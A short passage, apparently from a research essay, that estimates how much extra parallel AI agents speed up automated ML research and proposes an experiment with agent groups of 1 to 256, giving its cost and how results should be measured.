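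*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) fixed the total amount of text instead of the time. Fifteen workers used up this text budget about seven times as fast as one, which would correspond to a λ of about 0.7. But that is the speedup in producing text, not in reaching a given score, so it is little help in estimating how much work was duplicated.

A full test could start groups of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents from the same speedrun record. At METR's maximum of about $2,000 a day for each agent and its experiments, two days would cost about $1.4 million. A second set of groups, each with the same number of chips, would separate the effect of more agents from that of more experiments. The test should measure how long each group takes to reach a given training time, as well as how much it reduces training time in two days. Larger groups that get further face harder improvements, so the two-day results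 alone could make extra agents look less useful than they are.
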